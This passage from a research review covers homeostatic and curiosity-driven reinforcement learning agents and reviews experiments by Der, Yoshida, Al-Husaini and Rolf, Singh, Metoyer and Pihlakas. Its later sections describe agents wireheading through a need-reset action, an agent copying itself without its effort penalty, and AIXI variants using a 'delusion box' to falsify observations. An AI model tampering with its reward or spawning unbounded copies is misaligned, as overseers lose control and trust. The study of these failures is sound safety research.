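The squared error is now ξ²/*c*². With a disturbance of 0.1, it is 0.04 if *c* = 0.5 and 0.0025 if *c* = 2. Learning therefore raises *c* until standing still becomes unstable, and the robot starts moving in whichever direction the disturbance pushes it. In a real controller, the speed levels off. For example, if the next speed is tanh(*cx*) with *c* = 2, the robot settles at about 96% of its maximum speed.

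Der calls this principle homeokinesis, a counterpart to homeostasis that maintains a pattern of movement instead of a fixed state. The controller also had an adjustable bias, which made the robot reverse occasionally. A collision greatly increased the disturbance, so the robot learned quickly and turned back almost at once. Der and Liebscher report that the robot could operate in nearly any surroundings without getting stuck in corners. A larger robot with a camera gradually started moving over several minutes, then reacted to a hanging ball and eventually followed a freely moving one. However, the designers had programmed its vision to pick out the ball's colour, so the robot hadn't learned on its own that the ball was worth watching.

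Der (2008), in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, applied the method to simulated bodies that had many joints and could sense only their joint angles. A four-legged "dog" started out doing nothing, and after about an hour it was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. In an arena with three barriers of increasing height, it crossed the first two and sometimes climbed over the third. A snake in a narrow pit coiled around the walls and occasionally sprang out. A humanoid with 15 joint movements did something like push-ups and rolled over, and two humanoids in a small arena appeared to wrestle.

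Der describes typical runs and doesn't compare them with robots that moved at random. He stresses that the dog had no goal of crossing barriers and often turned back. After 10 to 20 hours, the humanoid on open ground used fewer poses and movements but kept each up for longer. This may be partly because Der had added a second network to help it retain patterns.

Homeokinesis makes inaction unstable without any threat to the robot's survival. It needs some noise, because the time-loop error in the example is 0 for every *c* when the noise ξ is 0. It gives the robot no preference for food over any other object. A robot that had to recharge its battery would reach the charger only by accident, unless its designers added another objective.

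### What homeostatic agents learn

Agents with bodily needs do have a reason to reach the charger, and in a realistic body they must first learn to move. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, simulated agents given homeostatic rewards learned whole-body movement as a side effect, because they had to reach food when hungry. The review also reports that the approach works on real robots. It describes another study, by Dulberg and colleagues, in which separate sub-agents each learned to meet one need and competed to choose the next action. This division improved efficiency in complex environments.

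In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether such agents choose food as animals do. Their agent had four legs and eight motorised joints, and was placed in a walled area with ten red and ten blue balls of food. It sensed its posture, the distance to food in different directions, and its levels of two invented nutrients.

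Both nutrients had a set point of 0, and the agent died if either left the range from −1 to 1. In the basic version, each fell by 0.00015 per step, with 20 steps per second. An agent that started at its set points and did nothing would die after about five and a half minutes, though an episode could last 50 minutes. Eating a ball raised one nutrient by 0.1, enough for about 33 seconds. Eating eleven balls of one colour in quick succession could also kill an agent, so it couldn't always eat whatever was nearest.

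The reward was

100 × (reduction in squared distance from the set points) − cost of bad posture − cost of effort.

The agent earned 9 points, before penalties, for a ball that reduced a deficit from 0.5 to 0.4, but only 1 for a ball that reduced it from 0.1 to 0. The posture penalty encouraged the agent to stay upright, so its reward wasn't purely homeostatic. The effort penalty made standing still slightly more attractive, and only the agent's needs could outweigh it.

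To compare the agents with animals, Yoshida and colleagues used a method from nutritional biology. Researchers give an animal only one kind of food, with the wrong balance of nutrients, and measure how much it eats. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of red and blue nutrients, but its food contains twice as much red as blue. It can't meet both targets, so it has to compromise:

| Rule of compromise | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
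|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the combined target | 12 | 6 |
| Make the excess of one equal to the shortage of the other | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Regulate blue and ignore red | 20 | 10 |

Biologists have found all three patterns in animals. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced them by giving their agents different metabolisms while keeping the learning algorithm and reward formula the same. In the second case, for example, the agent's body could use an excess of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. Changing how much each need counted also changed the agents' long-term diet. A designer can therefore influence what a homeostatic agent does over long periods by changing its body, without specifying any movements.

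These agents had to learn much more than the one in the two-need toy room, but most of the difficulty came from controlling their legs and finding balls. Once both nutrients were near their set points, the reward gave the agents no reason to do anything else.

### Needs in continuous time

Laurencon and colleagues addressed the flaw they had found in the original theory by letting the agent's internal state change continuously, even when it does nothing. They prove that maximising drive reduction still amounts to minimising deviation. In continuous time, the relationship is

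*V* = *D* + ln(γ) × *J*,

where *V* is the return, *D* is the current drive and *J* is the discounted total of future drive. The logarithm of γ is negative, so a policy that makes *J* smaller makes *V* larger.

The simulated agent lived in a closed area with four resources at fixed places, each meeting a different need. It could walk, run, turn, eat or sleep. Moving without rest built up muscle fatigue, which prevented it first from running and then from walking. If it went too long without sleep, it could only sleep. Because the agent sometimes needed rest, a policy that included rest wasn't necessarily degenerate.

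The agent could sense how far it was from each set point, but had to learn how its body worked and what its actions did. It trained one neural network to predict changes in its state and another to estimate *J*. After training, Laurencon and colleagues made the agent lack one resource at a time and mapped its estimate of *J* across the area. The estimate was lower near the resource it needed, which indicates that it had learned where to go for each need. The maps don't show how long the agent survived or how well it would have done with another reward. The resources were unlimited and never moved, so once the agent had learned where they were, it could survive by repeating the same route.

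A later version, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), used two resources with different set points and started the agent with low levels of both. The researchers again report that the agent learned to regulate itself as its internal state kept changing. The agent had to learn which need to meet first, whereas some earlier models had these priorities set from outside.

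### Rewarding survival itself

Yoshida's 2018 agents had a more direct objective, which was to maximise the probability of surviving over many steps. He redefined the goal of Ashby's homeostat in this way and derived a reward that lets reinforcement learning pursue it. Small differences in the chance of surviving each step compound over a long life. An agent with a 99% chance per step has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, while one with a 99.9% chance per step has a 90% chance.

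The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, including when they had to rely on visual input. A single reward formula produced all of these behaviours, so Yoshida didn't need separate rewards for eating and avoiding poison. But if one place offered endless food and no danger, an agent that maximised its chance of survival would have no reason to leave, much like the four-legged robot that earned a point for every time step it stayed alive and learned to stand still.

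More recent proposals suggest that bodily needs might eventually also lead agents to explore. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, propose a "mortal agent" whose only built-in goal is to maintain homeostasis. They would give it a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next, and train it to also learn how to adapt to new situations. They hypothesise that curiosity and an internal model of the world would emerge because both help the agent stay alive, but they haven't tested this experimentally. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, takes up the part of the hypothesis about learning to adapt.

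The environment would have to make such adaptation necessary. An agent can survive by memorising the route between food and water if they are always in the same places, but if they move between lifetimes, it has to search each time and benefits from remembering where it has already looked. Even then, it would have no reason to explore further than its needs required unless its designers also rewarded curiosity.

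## Curiosity and bodily needs combined

An agent driven only by curiosity may starve, and one driven only by bodily needs may do nothing once it is fed. An obvious response is to give the agent both motives. Yoshida and colleagues regard them as complementary, since curiosity can help an agent find what its body needs. But the agent also has to divide its time between them. For example, an agent that has found water has to keep returning to it while it searches for food.

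### Three combination rules

Let *N*(π) be the return that a policy π earns for meeting bodily needs, and *C*(π) the return it earns from an intrinsic objective. A designer can combine them in three ways:

- **Weighted sum:** maximise *w*_N *N*(π) + *w*_C *C*(π), where the weights are fixed numbers.
- **Strict priority:** among the policies with the highest *N*(π), choose the one with the highest *C*(π).
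- **Constraint:** maximise *C*(π) subject to *N*(π) ≥ *b*, where *b* is a minimum that the designer sets.

Suppose the agent in the toy room has nothing left to learn there, but a trapdoor leads to a cellar with no food and no way out. If it enters with a full energy store, it sees ten new scenes and then dies. Each scene earns 20 bits of curiosity reward, and each step alive earns 1 point. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

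| Policy | Staying alive | Curiosity | Sum with equal weights | Sum with triple weight on staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room and eat regularly | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Enter the cellar | 9.6 | 191 | 201 | 220 |

With equal weights, the agent enters the cellar. Tripling the weight on staying alive keeps it out, but if each scene were worth 30 bits, entering would score about 316 and the agent would go in even with the tripled weight. A designer who knew the largest possible curiosity reward could choose a safe weight, but the novelty of an unfamiliar place is hard to know in advance.

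Under strict priority, the agent stays out of the cellar, however interesting it is, because curiosity only decides between policies that keep the agent alive equally well. A constraint of *N* ≥ 90 also keeps it out. But neither rule protects an agent that has never seen the cellar, because it might enter expecting to find food.

Strict priority can also prevent curiosity from having any effect. If *N* is the return from drive reduction, an agent that starts at the food with a full store gets 0 for staying there and about −4.5 for eating every tenth step. Only staying gets the highest score, so the agent never explores. With a constraint of *N* ≥ −5, it could use the nine steps between meals for whatever its intrinsic objective favours, which is still watching the screen if it seeks prediction errors.

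Animals don't seem to follow a strict priority either. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. It also mentions work by Uchibe and Doya that uses the constraint rule, with extrinsic rewards as the constraints and intrinsic rewards as the objective.

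### Al-Husaini and Rolf's test

A drone that searches for new charging stations may run out of battery on the way. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, use this example to explain why the usual weighted sum is risky. They compared it with C-MORE, a softer form of priority that scores each option by

−Σ exp(−(*V*ₖ − *c*ₖ)).

Here *V*ₖ is the future reward the agent expects for objective *k*, and a larger *c*ₖ gives that objective higher priority. Suppose an agent has one bodily need with *c* = 5, and curiosity with *c* = 0:

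| Situation | Option | Need value | Curiosity value | Sum with equal weights | C-MORE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly fed | Eat | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3.7 |
| Poorly fed | Explore | 0 | 10 | 10 | −148.4 |
| Well fed | Eat | 12 | 0 | 12 | −1.0 |
| Well fed | Explore | 9 | 2 | 11 | −0.2 |

The C-MORE agent eats when it is poorly fed and explores when it is well fed, while the agent with the weighted sum does the opposite. When the C-MORE agent is poorly fed, no amount of curiosity could make exploring the better option, because the curiosity term can never be greater than 0. When it is well fed, it gives up some food to explore, which strict priority would not allow.

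Al-Husaini and Rolf tested both methods in two grids, one 7 × 7 and the other 7 × 20. The agent started in an isolated corner with few resources. Better resources were further away, among squares that damaged its energy or health. In half of the tests, energy and health counted as a single need, which made the problem easier for the weighted sum. Each agent also earned a reward for visiting squares it had rarely seen. Each test had 10 runs of 100,000 steps.

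Al-Husaini and Rolf mainly compared the total reward for each objective. The table shows how often the total for a need was significantly below zero:

| Grid | Need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health combined | 43.8% of steps | 1.1% |
| Small | Energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small | Health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large | Energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large | Energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
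| Large | Health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

Al-Husaini and Rolf conclude that the linear agent, which used the weighted sum, explored too much and took unnecessary risks. The C-MORE agent avoided this without giving up much exploration. It found the best resources faster in the small grid and explored about as well in the large one, where the linear agent had trouble finding the third and richest resource.

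The experiment is weaker evidence about survival. An agent lost energy only when it moved, so standing still was safe, and a negative total didn't kill it. The program restarted the agent every 100 or 250 steps. The C-MORE agent had a reason to look for resources mainly because *c* = 5 created an artificial deficit. Al-Husaini and Rolf don't report trying several weights for the linear agent, and a higher weight on energy might have made it more careful.

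There is also a problem with the novelty reward as printed, which is

5 arctan(6*N*(1 − *n*/*t*) + 15),

where *N* is the number of states and *n*/*t* is the share of steps the agent has spent in the current one. This always lies between 7.5 and 7.9, so it hardly distinguishes new squares from familiar ones. It is probably not the exact formula they used, because they report that curiosity totals were sometimes negative.

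### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues let a search decide how much curiosity an agent should have. They distinguish reward, which the agent tries to maximise, from fitness, which stands for evolutionary success. The best reward function is

*r** = argmax E[*F*(*h*ᵣ)],

where *h*ᵣ is the life of an agent that learns from reward *r*, *F* is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over the environments in which the agent might live.

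In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions for an agent whose fitness was the number of times it ate. The agent lived in a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step.

In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function encouraged agents to open boxes as well as to eat, so they played with the empty boxes and already knew how to find and open them when the food appeared. They then ran back and forth between the two boxes, which was usually quicker than waiting for one to close. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside a single box. Some reward functions encouraged too much play, and agents opened boxes even more often but did not take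 the time to eat.

Another experiment used a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and the agent couldn't see the worm until it reached that end. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action the agent hadn't recently taken in the same place.

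The best weights emphasized the second term far more. Agents with these weights ate several orders of magnitude more than agents rewarded only for eating. The latter usually got stuck because their model of the world predicted food where they had eaten before, and even random agents did much better than they did. Unlike novelty based on counting visits, this reward doesn't run out, because a corridor becomes interesting again if the agent stays away long enough.

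Curiosity helped the agents in these experiments because they had limitations. In the grid with boxes, they didn't live long enough to learn the best policy from food alone. In the corridors, they couldn't see the worm or take account of where they had already looked. Singh and colleagues say that a simple reward for fitness would be enough in the boxes experiment if the world stayed the same and agents had enough time and a suitable learning algorithm.

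This also explains why a correction that leaves the best policies unchanged, like the ones for curiosity bonuses, wouldn't necessarily help. In the corridors, an agent rewarded only for eating got stuck by following the policy that looked best to it, so the bonus had to change its behaviour permanently.

The results also support rewarding eating directly, as the best reward functions in both experiments did. In the corridors, an agent without this reward would eat a worm only by accident, even when standing on it. A penalty for being hungry can also encourage exploration. Agents in the boxes experiment initially valued every action at about zero, so the penalty made actions they had tried look worse than those they hadn't.

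However, the agents couldn't starve, and their fitness was the number of meals they ate. The experiments therefore don't show whether the threat of death could replace a reward for eating. Hafner's curious agents in Crafter faced that threat, and they hardly ever ate.

### Familiarity is not a bodily need

Some agents described as both curious and "homeostatic" have no bodily needs at all. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, mention animals' need for food, water and heat, but what they add to curiosity is a pull towards familiar behaviour. Their agent has two models that predict its next state. Both know its current state and action, but one also knows which action it will take after that. The reward is

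*r* = (error of the ordinary model) − α × (error of the better-informed model).

The agent therefore prefers situations that the ordinary model predicts poorly but the better-informed model predicts more accurately. If α is 0, this is ordinary curiosity about prediction errors.

Suppose both models have an error of 3 at the screen in the toy room. The errors are equal because knowing the agent's next action doesn't help to predict the picture. The reward for watching is then 3 if α = 0, 0 if α = 1 and −18 if α = 7. The benefit of a large α is that it keeps the agent away from noise. The danger is that it also makes the corner, where both errors are 0, more attractive than the screen.

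Magrans de Abril and Kanai tested the reward in a simulated space with three rooms, using 150,000 episodes of 10 steps. As α increased, the agent spent more time near the doors, where its movements were harder to predict, and its model became more accurate. With α = 7, the model's mean squared error was 0.87. An agent that moved at random had a slightly lower error, 0.67, but every episode started in a random place, so it could see the whole space without travelling far. When every episode started in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room only 145 times, far less often than any of the curious agents.

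*A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (2018), by the same authors, combines this reward with empowerment. The paper presents the combination as a way to control how information flows between an agent and its environment, which again involves no food or energy.

Yu and colleagues use the word "homeostatic" to describe boredom. They compare their agent to a thrower and a catcher. The thrower chooses actions and knows what their results will be, while the catcher has to predict the results without being told the action. The agent earns a reward whenever the catcher's predictions improve. Once the catcher can predict a kind of throw, the agent gets bored with it and has to find another.

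The experiment used a simulated landscape where some places attracted the agent and others repelled it. Each agent moved around for 30,000 steps and then continued training its model on what it had seen. Over 128 runs per method, agents driven by boredom learned significantly more accurate models than agents rewarded for ordinary learning progress. A model trained on evenly spread data from the whole landscape was still about 30% better.

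These agents could not run out of anything or die, so their success shows how boredom affects learning but not how an agent should balance learning against hunger. Boredom is also a less lasting reason to act than hunger, because hunger returns by itself, while a bored agent needs to find something new and a small world may have nothing new left. Yu and colleagues recognise that an agent whose catcher has nothing left to learn could stop acting, which might save energy, but they chose to have it look for new outcomes instead.

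### Ringstrom's alternative to reward

In *Reward is not Necessary*, Thomas Ringstrom (2022) proposes that an agent should value food for what eating lets it do afterward. Ringstrom's agent has internal states, such as energy, that can trap it in an absorbing state if it doesn't act. The agent has no reward signal and chooses goals by how much they increase its empowerment, a change Ringstrom calls valence.

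Suppose a thirsty agent has time for only 2 different plans before it dies, but could carry out any of 16 after drinking. If it can reliably tell their results apart, drinking raises its empowerment from log₂ 2 = 1 bit to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, a gain of 3 bits. Drinking again when it isn't thirsty adds nothing, while a key that doubles its options from 16 to 32 adds 1 bit. The agent can therefore compare water with a key without a designer assigning them weights, and water is worth more to it when it is thirsty. In a talk summarised by Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), Ringstrom instead uses the example of losing a passport, and explains the panic as a sudden loss of possible futures.

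Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to long plans. If *G* is the agent's model of what its plans will do, the agent chooses the plan μ that maximises

E[ℰ(*G* | *s*_μ) − ℰ(*G* | *s*)],

where *s* is its current state, *s*_μ is the state after the plan, and ℰ is empowerment. Both states include bodily variables as well as the agent's location and possessions.

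Every plan starts from the same state, so the plan with the largest gain in empowerment also ends with the highest empowerment. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as empowerment. In the toy room, the agent would eat to keep its options open, then return to the panel.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that the time horizon strongly affects what an empowered agent does. If the toy agent has five units of energy left but considers only the next three steps, it can't foresee starving.

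Ringstrom and Schrater treat bodily needs as constraints while the agent carries out a plan. For each state *x*, they calculate the highest probability of reaching a goal before breaking a constraint:

κ(*x*) = max [*f*₁(*x*, *a*) + *f*₂(*x*, *a*) E[κ(*x*′)]],

where the maximum is over actions *a*. The first term is the probability of reaching the goal now without breaking a constraint. In the second, *f*₂ is the probability that neither has happened yet, so the agent can continue. If a short route has three steps with a 5% risk each, κ is about 0.86. A route of six steps with a 1% risk each gives about 0.94, so the agent takes the longer one. Making the goal more attractive can't change this choice, because the formula contains no reward.

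However, this doesn't limit the risk of dying. In the main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, and must drink from a lake to stay alive. The best plan has only a 0.3 probability of success and a 0.7 probability of breaking a constraint. An agent that had to complete this task would still try, since doing nothing has no chance of success. To make it refuse, a designer would need to add a separate limit on risk or a way for the agent to reject the goal, perhaps based on how much empowerment it could lose.

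The evidence that valence can balance bodily needs is also limited. Ringstrom and Schrater's demonstration of empowerment gain keeps the badger's internal states fixed, so it shows the value of a key but not of water. Their agent also needs a model of its body and environment, and searching its plans can take exponentially longer as tasks grow.

### Experiments that vary only the body

To find out what bodily needs add to curiosity, researchers would have to keep the intrinsic objective fixed and change only the needs. For example, they could train agents with the same novelty reward in three bodies: one that never gets hungry, one whose hunger lowers the reward, and one that dies if it doesn't eat. They could then compare how much of the environment each agent explores and how much time it spends on noise or toys between meals.

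Such experiments are very rare, and there may be none from 2025 or 2026. Al-Husaini and Rolf changed the combination rule rather than the body, and Belikov has proposed a suitable comparison but not reported results. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using internal variables to simultaneously constrain an agent, contribute to its reward and guide its exploration, which would make these effects harder to measure separately. Metoyer instead studied whether a standard learning algorithm will exploit a homeostatic reward even when the return from doing so is capped.

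## Exploited homeostatic rewards and learned self-preservation

An agent can relieve its hunger by eating or by tampering with its hunger signal, which researchers call wireheading. A homeostatic reward seems fairly safe from wireheading, because an agent can't relieve more need than it started with. In November 2026, Metoyer tested this by giving agents artificial needs and an action that reset those needs.

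### Three needs and a reset action

The agents had to solve two MiniGrid puzzles. In DoorKey, they had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, they had 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. An agent that succeeded at step *t* of a possible *T* received a task reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*.

Each agent also had three needs, called explore, grasp and open. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started every episode at 0.5 and grew by a small amount *g* per step. A view that the agent hadn't yet seen in that episode lowered the explore need by 0.1. Picking up an object brought the grasp need down to 0, and unlocking a door did the same for the open need. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward was the reduction in drive, which here was the sum of the squared needs:

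*D* = *h*²(explore) + *h*²(grasp) + *h*²(open)

MiniGrid has an action called "done" that does nothing in either puzzle. For some agents, Metoyer turned it into a reset that set all three needs to 0. An agent that used it at the start of an episode immediately earned 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

### Why the agent can't earn more than 0.75

The rewards cancel as they did in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. Over an episode of *T* steps, this gives

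return = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²*D*_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹*D*_T.

Drive is never negative, so the two subtracted terms can't increase the agent's return from the needs, which is at most *D*₀, or 0.75, whatever the agent does. The reset action doesn't change this limit, since it only makes one of the later drives 0.

Pressing repeatedly shows how the cap works. Suppose *g* is 1/160 and the agent presses once, then waits ten steps. Each need grows to 0.0625 and the drive to about 0.012. The agent loses that amount of reward while its needs grow and gets it back when it presses again.

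Solving the puzzle earns a higher return. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of about 0.98, in addition to any relief. Metoyer examined 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that, at every growth rate used in training, each layout had a solution with a return above 0.75. When the reset action was available, the best solutions used it once or twice and still finished the puzzle, with returns of at least 1.46 in DoorKey.

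### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. In some runs, the program also rescaled its estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected, normalising them within each batch of experience.

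| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalised | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the reset action cut the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. Agents with the reset got the key in 73–92% of episodes, depending on the settings, but opened the door in only 14–17%, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit.

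These agents pressed the button on 6–10% of steps when their needs grew slowly and 19–27% when they grew faster, compared with about 14% for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. Their behaviour as a whole stayed close to random. When Metoyer replayed the final policies, their total return was about 0.7, less than half of what the best solutions earned. Degenerate solutions score at or near the maximum, so these policies are not degenerate. The reward favoured solving the puzzle, but PPO failed to learn to do so.

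Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that acts at random presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already gets nearly all the relief available. It can still learn from its needs, but mostly about when to press. The agent also reaches the goal now and then, but this reward is rare and competes with the frequent effects of pressing. The training records fit this account. Half of the DoorKey agents with a reset had reached the goal by about step 27,000, but only 7 of the 77 runs that found the goal and ended in failure had partly learned the task before losing it.

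The needs helped agents solve the task, but agents that could satisfy them at will with the reset action did worse than agents with no needs. In DoorKey with normalisation, agents trained on the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs, agents with slowly growing needs solved all 20, and agents that could also reset these needs solved 1.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the reward every time an agent used the reset action, again in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation:

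| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

Metoyer had predicted that a cost of 0.1 would leave only about 3 runs solved. A rough calculation suggests why this cost worked so well. An agent that acts at random for a whole episode loses about 1.4 of its discounted return to it, more than the 0.75 it can get from its needs. A cost of 0.01 takes away only 0.14, so acting at random still brings a net gain. Metoyer didn't test any costs between the two.

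A designer can penalize tampering only if the program can detect it. Detection was easy in the experiment because there was only one way to tamper.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before the test runs, and the results did not support 9 of them. One of these was that growing needs would make agents learn faster, as hunger might. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs didn't grow. The needs helped mainly by rewarding agents for picking up keys and opening doors, which are steps towards the goal.

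The explore need by itself was a poor motive for exploring. Agents that had only this need solved 11 of 20 runs when the need grew very slowly and none when it grew at 1/160, while agents with a simple novelty bonus solved 17. This is evidence against the idea that a recurring need leads to better exploration, although these agents couldn't die from neglecting the need.

Some agents without the reset action kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the grasp need. In DoorKey with normalisation, none did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This left them worse off, because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum in the meantime. Metoyer thought that agents might develop this habit before they found the goal, and so tried starting some of them in the goal room early in training. The habit was just as common, with 10 of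 20 agents developing it. Metoyer also expected the habit to appear in KeyCorridor, but agents there soon gave it up.

All these results come from two small puzzles and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages an agent to act randomly. That setting could matter a lot, because the failed policies are close to random.

### The case for bounded goals

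Metoyer's question came partly from a proposal in AI safety. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that agents should have several goals with upper limits, like an animal's needs. Many people who worry about advanced AI imagine an agent that instead maximises one quantity without limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world.

Suppose the penalty is the squared distance from a target of 100 paperclips. Going from 90 to 100 improves the agent's score by 100 points, and going on to 110 loses those points. An agent that earned a point per paperclip would never have a reason to stop. Pihlakas argues that a limit lowers the stakes of each goal and so reduces the incentive for extreme actions. The limit should also weaken the effect of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone makes it a target.

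Several goals add a second safeguard, provided that a surplus of one thing can't make up for a lack of another. If an agent needs 5 units each of food and water, and its score is the total, 10 units of food and no water score the same as 5 of each. If the agent is instead penalized by the sum of the squared distances from the two targets, the penalty is 50 for the first combination and 0 for the second. For goals with no natural limit, such as earning money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that an agent eventually gains more by pursuing another goal.

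An agent that rests once its needs are met will disappoint a designer who wants exploration. Pihlakas counts this "laziness" as an advantage, because an agent that stops when its task is done causes fewer side effects.

### Standard agents on homeostatic tests

Pihlakas built a set of small grid environments to test whether agents can follow such goals, with early contributions from Joel Pyykkö. In one, agents score points for eating as much as they can. In others, they lose points if their level of food, or of food and drink, is too low or too high. Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms in several versions for about a million steps each, with 100 runs per version, and also tried a language model, GPT-4o mini, in a single run per test. The table gives average scores on maps that changed between episodes:

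| Test | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best trained agents were almost perfect at eating without limit but no better than chance at eating the right amount. On a fixed map, the best score for eating the right amount improved only to −72.91. The hand-written rules show that the tests were solvable, so the agents again failed to learn what the score rewarded.

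The agents may also have failed by doing too little rather than too much. GPT-4o mini and several trained agents scored exactly −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. We would expect identical scores from agents that never ate or drank, whereas agents that overate would probably have found the food at different times and ended with different scores.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map and asked two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep numbers near a target while random changes pushed them up and down. Each model had 10 trials of 100 steps and could see its past actions and rewards. Both mostly succeeded with one number, but with two they often started well and then pushed one far beyond its target.

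In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to a number that was already about 300 too high, then 20, then 25. It kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, and at step 99 added 325 units when the number was more than 10,000 above its target. Its rewards showed that this was making things worse. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models sometimes stopped correcting a number when it drifted, and in one case stopped correcting both numbers.

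Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when they are confused, or may continue the pattern of their own recent actions. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, since a language model is trained to continue text. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish selected examples instead of failure rates, and current models are far more capable than the two they tested. The results are therefore better evidence that such failures are possible than that they are common.

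### A lazy agent with a tireless helper

Critics of bounded goals object that an agent with little reason to act may still build another agent that does much more. Suppose an agent's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a penalty for effort. It is 99.99% sure that the paperclips are there, so building a fortress around them isn't worth the effort. But it might copy its own code, delete the effort penalty and run the copy. This takes little work, and the copy would build the fortress to make the paperclips slightly safer. Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't prevent this, because the agent can always become a little more certain that it has reached the limit.

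Pihlakas plans to test the problem with an agent that can create either well-behaved or runaway helpers and must learn to create only the well-behaved ones. He answers the objection by saying that bounded goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also denies that making the copy would have no downside for the agent. An agent with several goals would have to count any damage the copy did to its other goals, and a properly designed copy would share those goals and recognize that thicker walls bring diminishing returns.

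This reply assumes that the agent's goals cover whatever the copy might damage. If the agent needed only energy and paperclips, the copy could build its fortress on someone's farm without making the agent worse off.

### Agents that falsify what they observe

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that can gain as much as they like from tampering, whereas Metoyer's agents had little to gain. These agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. No real computer can run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if it learned perfectly. Each agent has a "delusion box", a program of its own choosing that can change its observations before it receives them.

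- An agent that seeks reward sets its reward to the maximum of 1 at every step.
- An agent that seeks a goal makes itself observe that it has achieved the goal, if this is quicker than achieving it.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions replaces the world with a sequence that is easy to predict, and so builds its own dark room.
- An agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box, because false observations teach it nothing about the world outside.

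The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having one, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box earns more than *P* per step, and ignoring it earns less than *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 in the real world, this happens at 67%.

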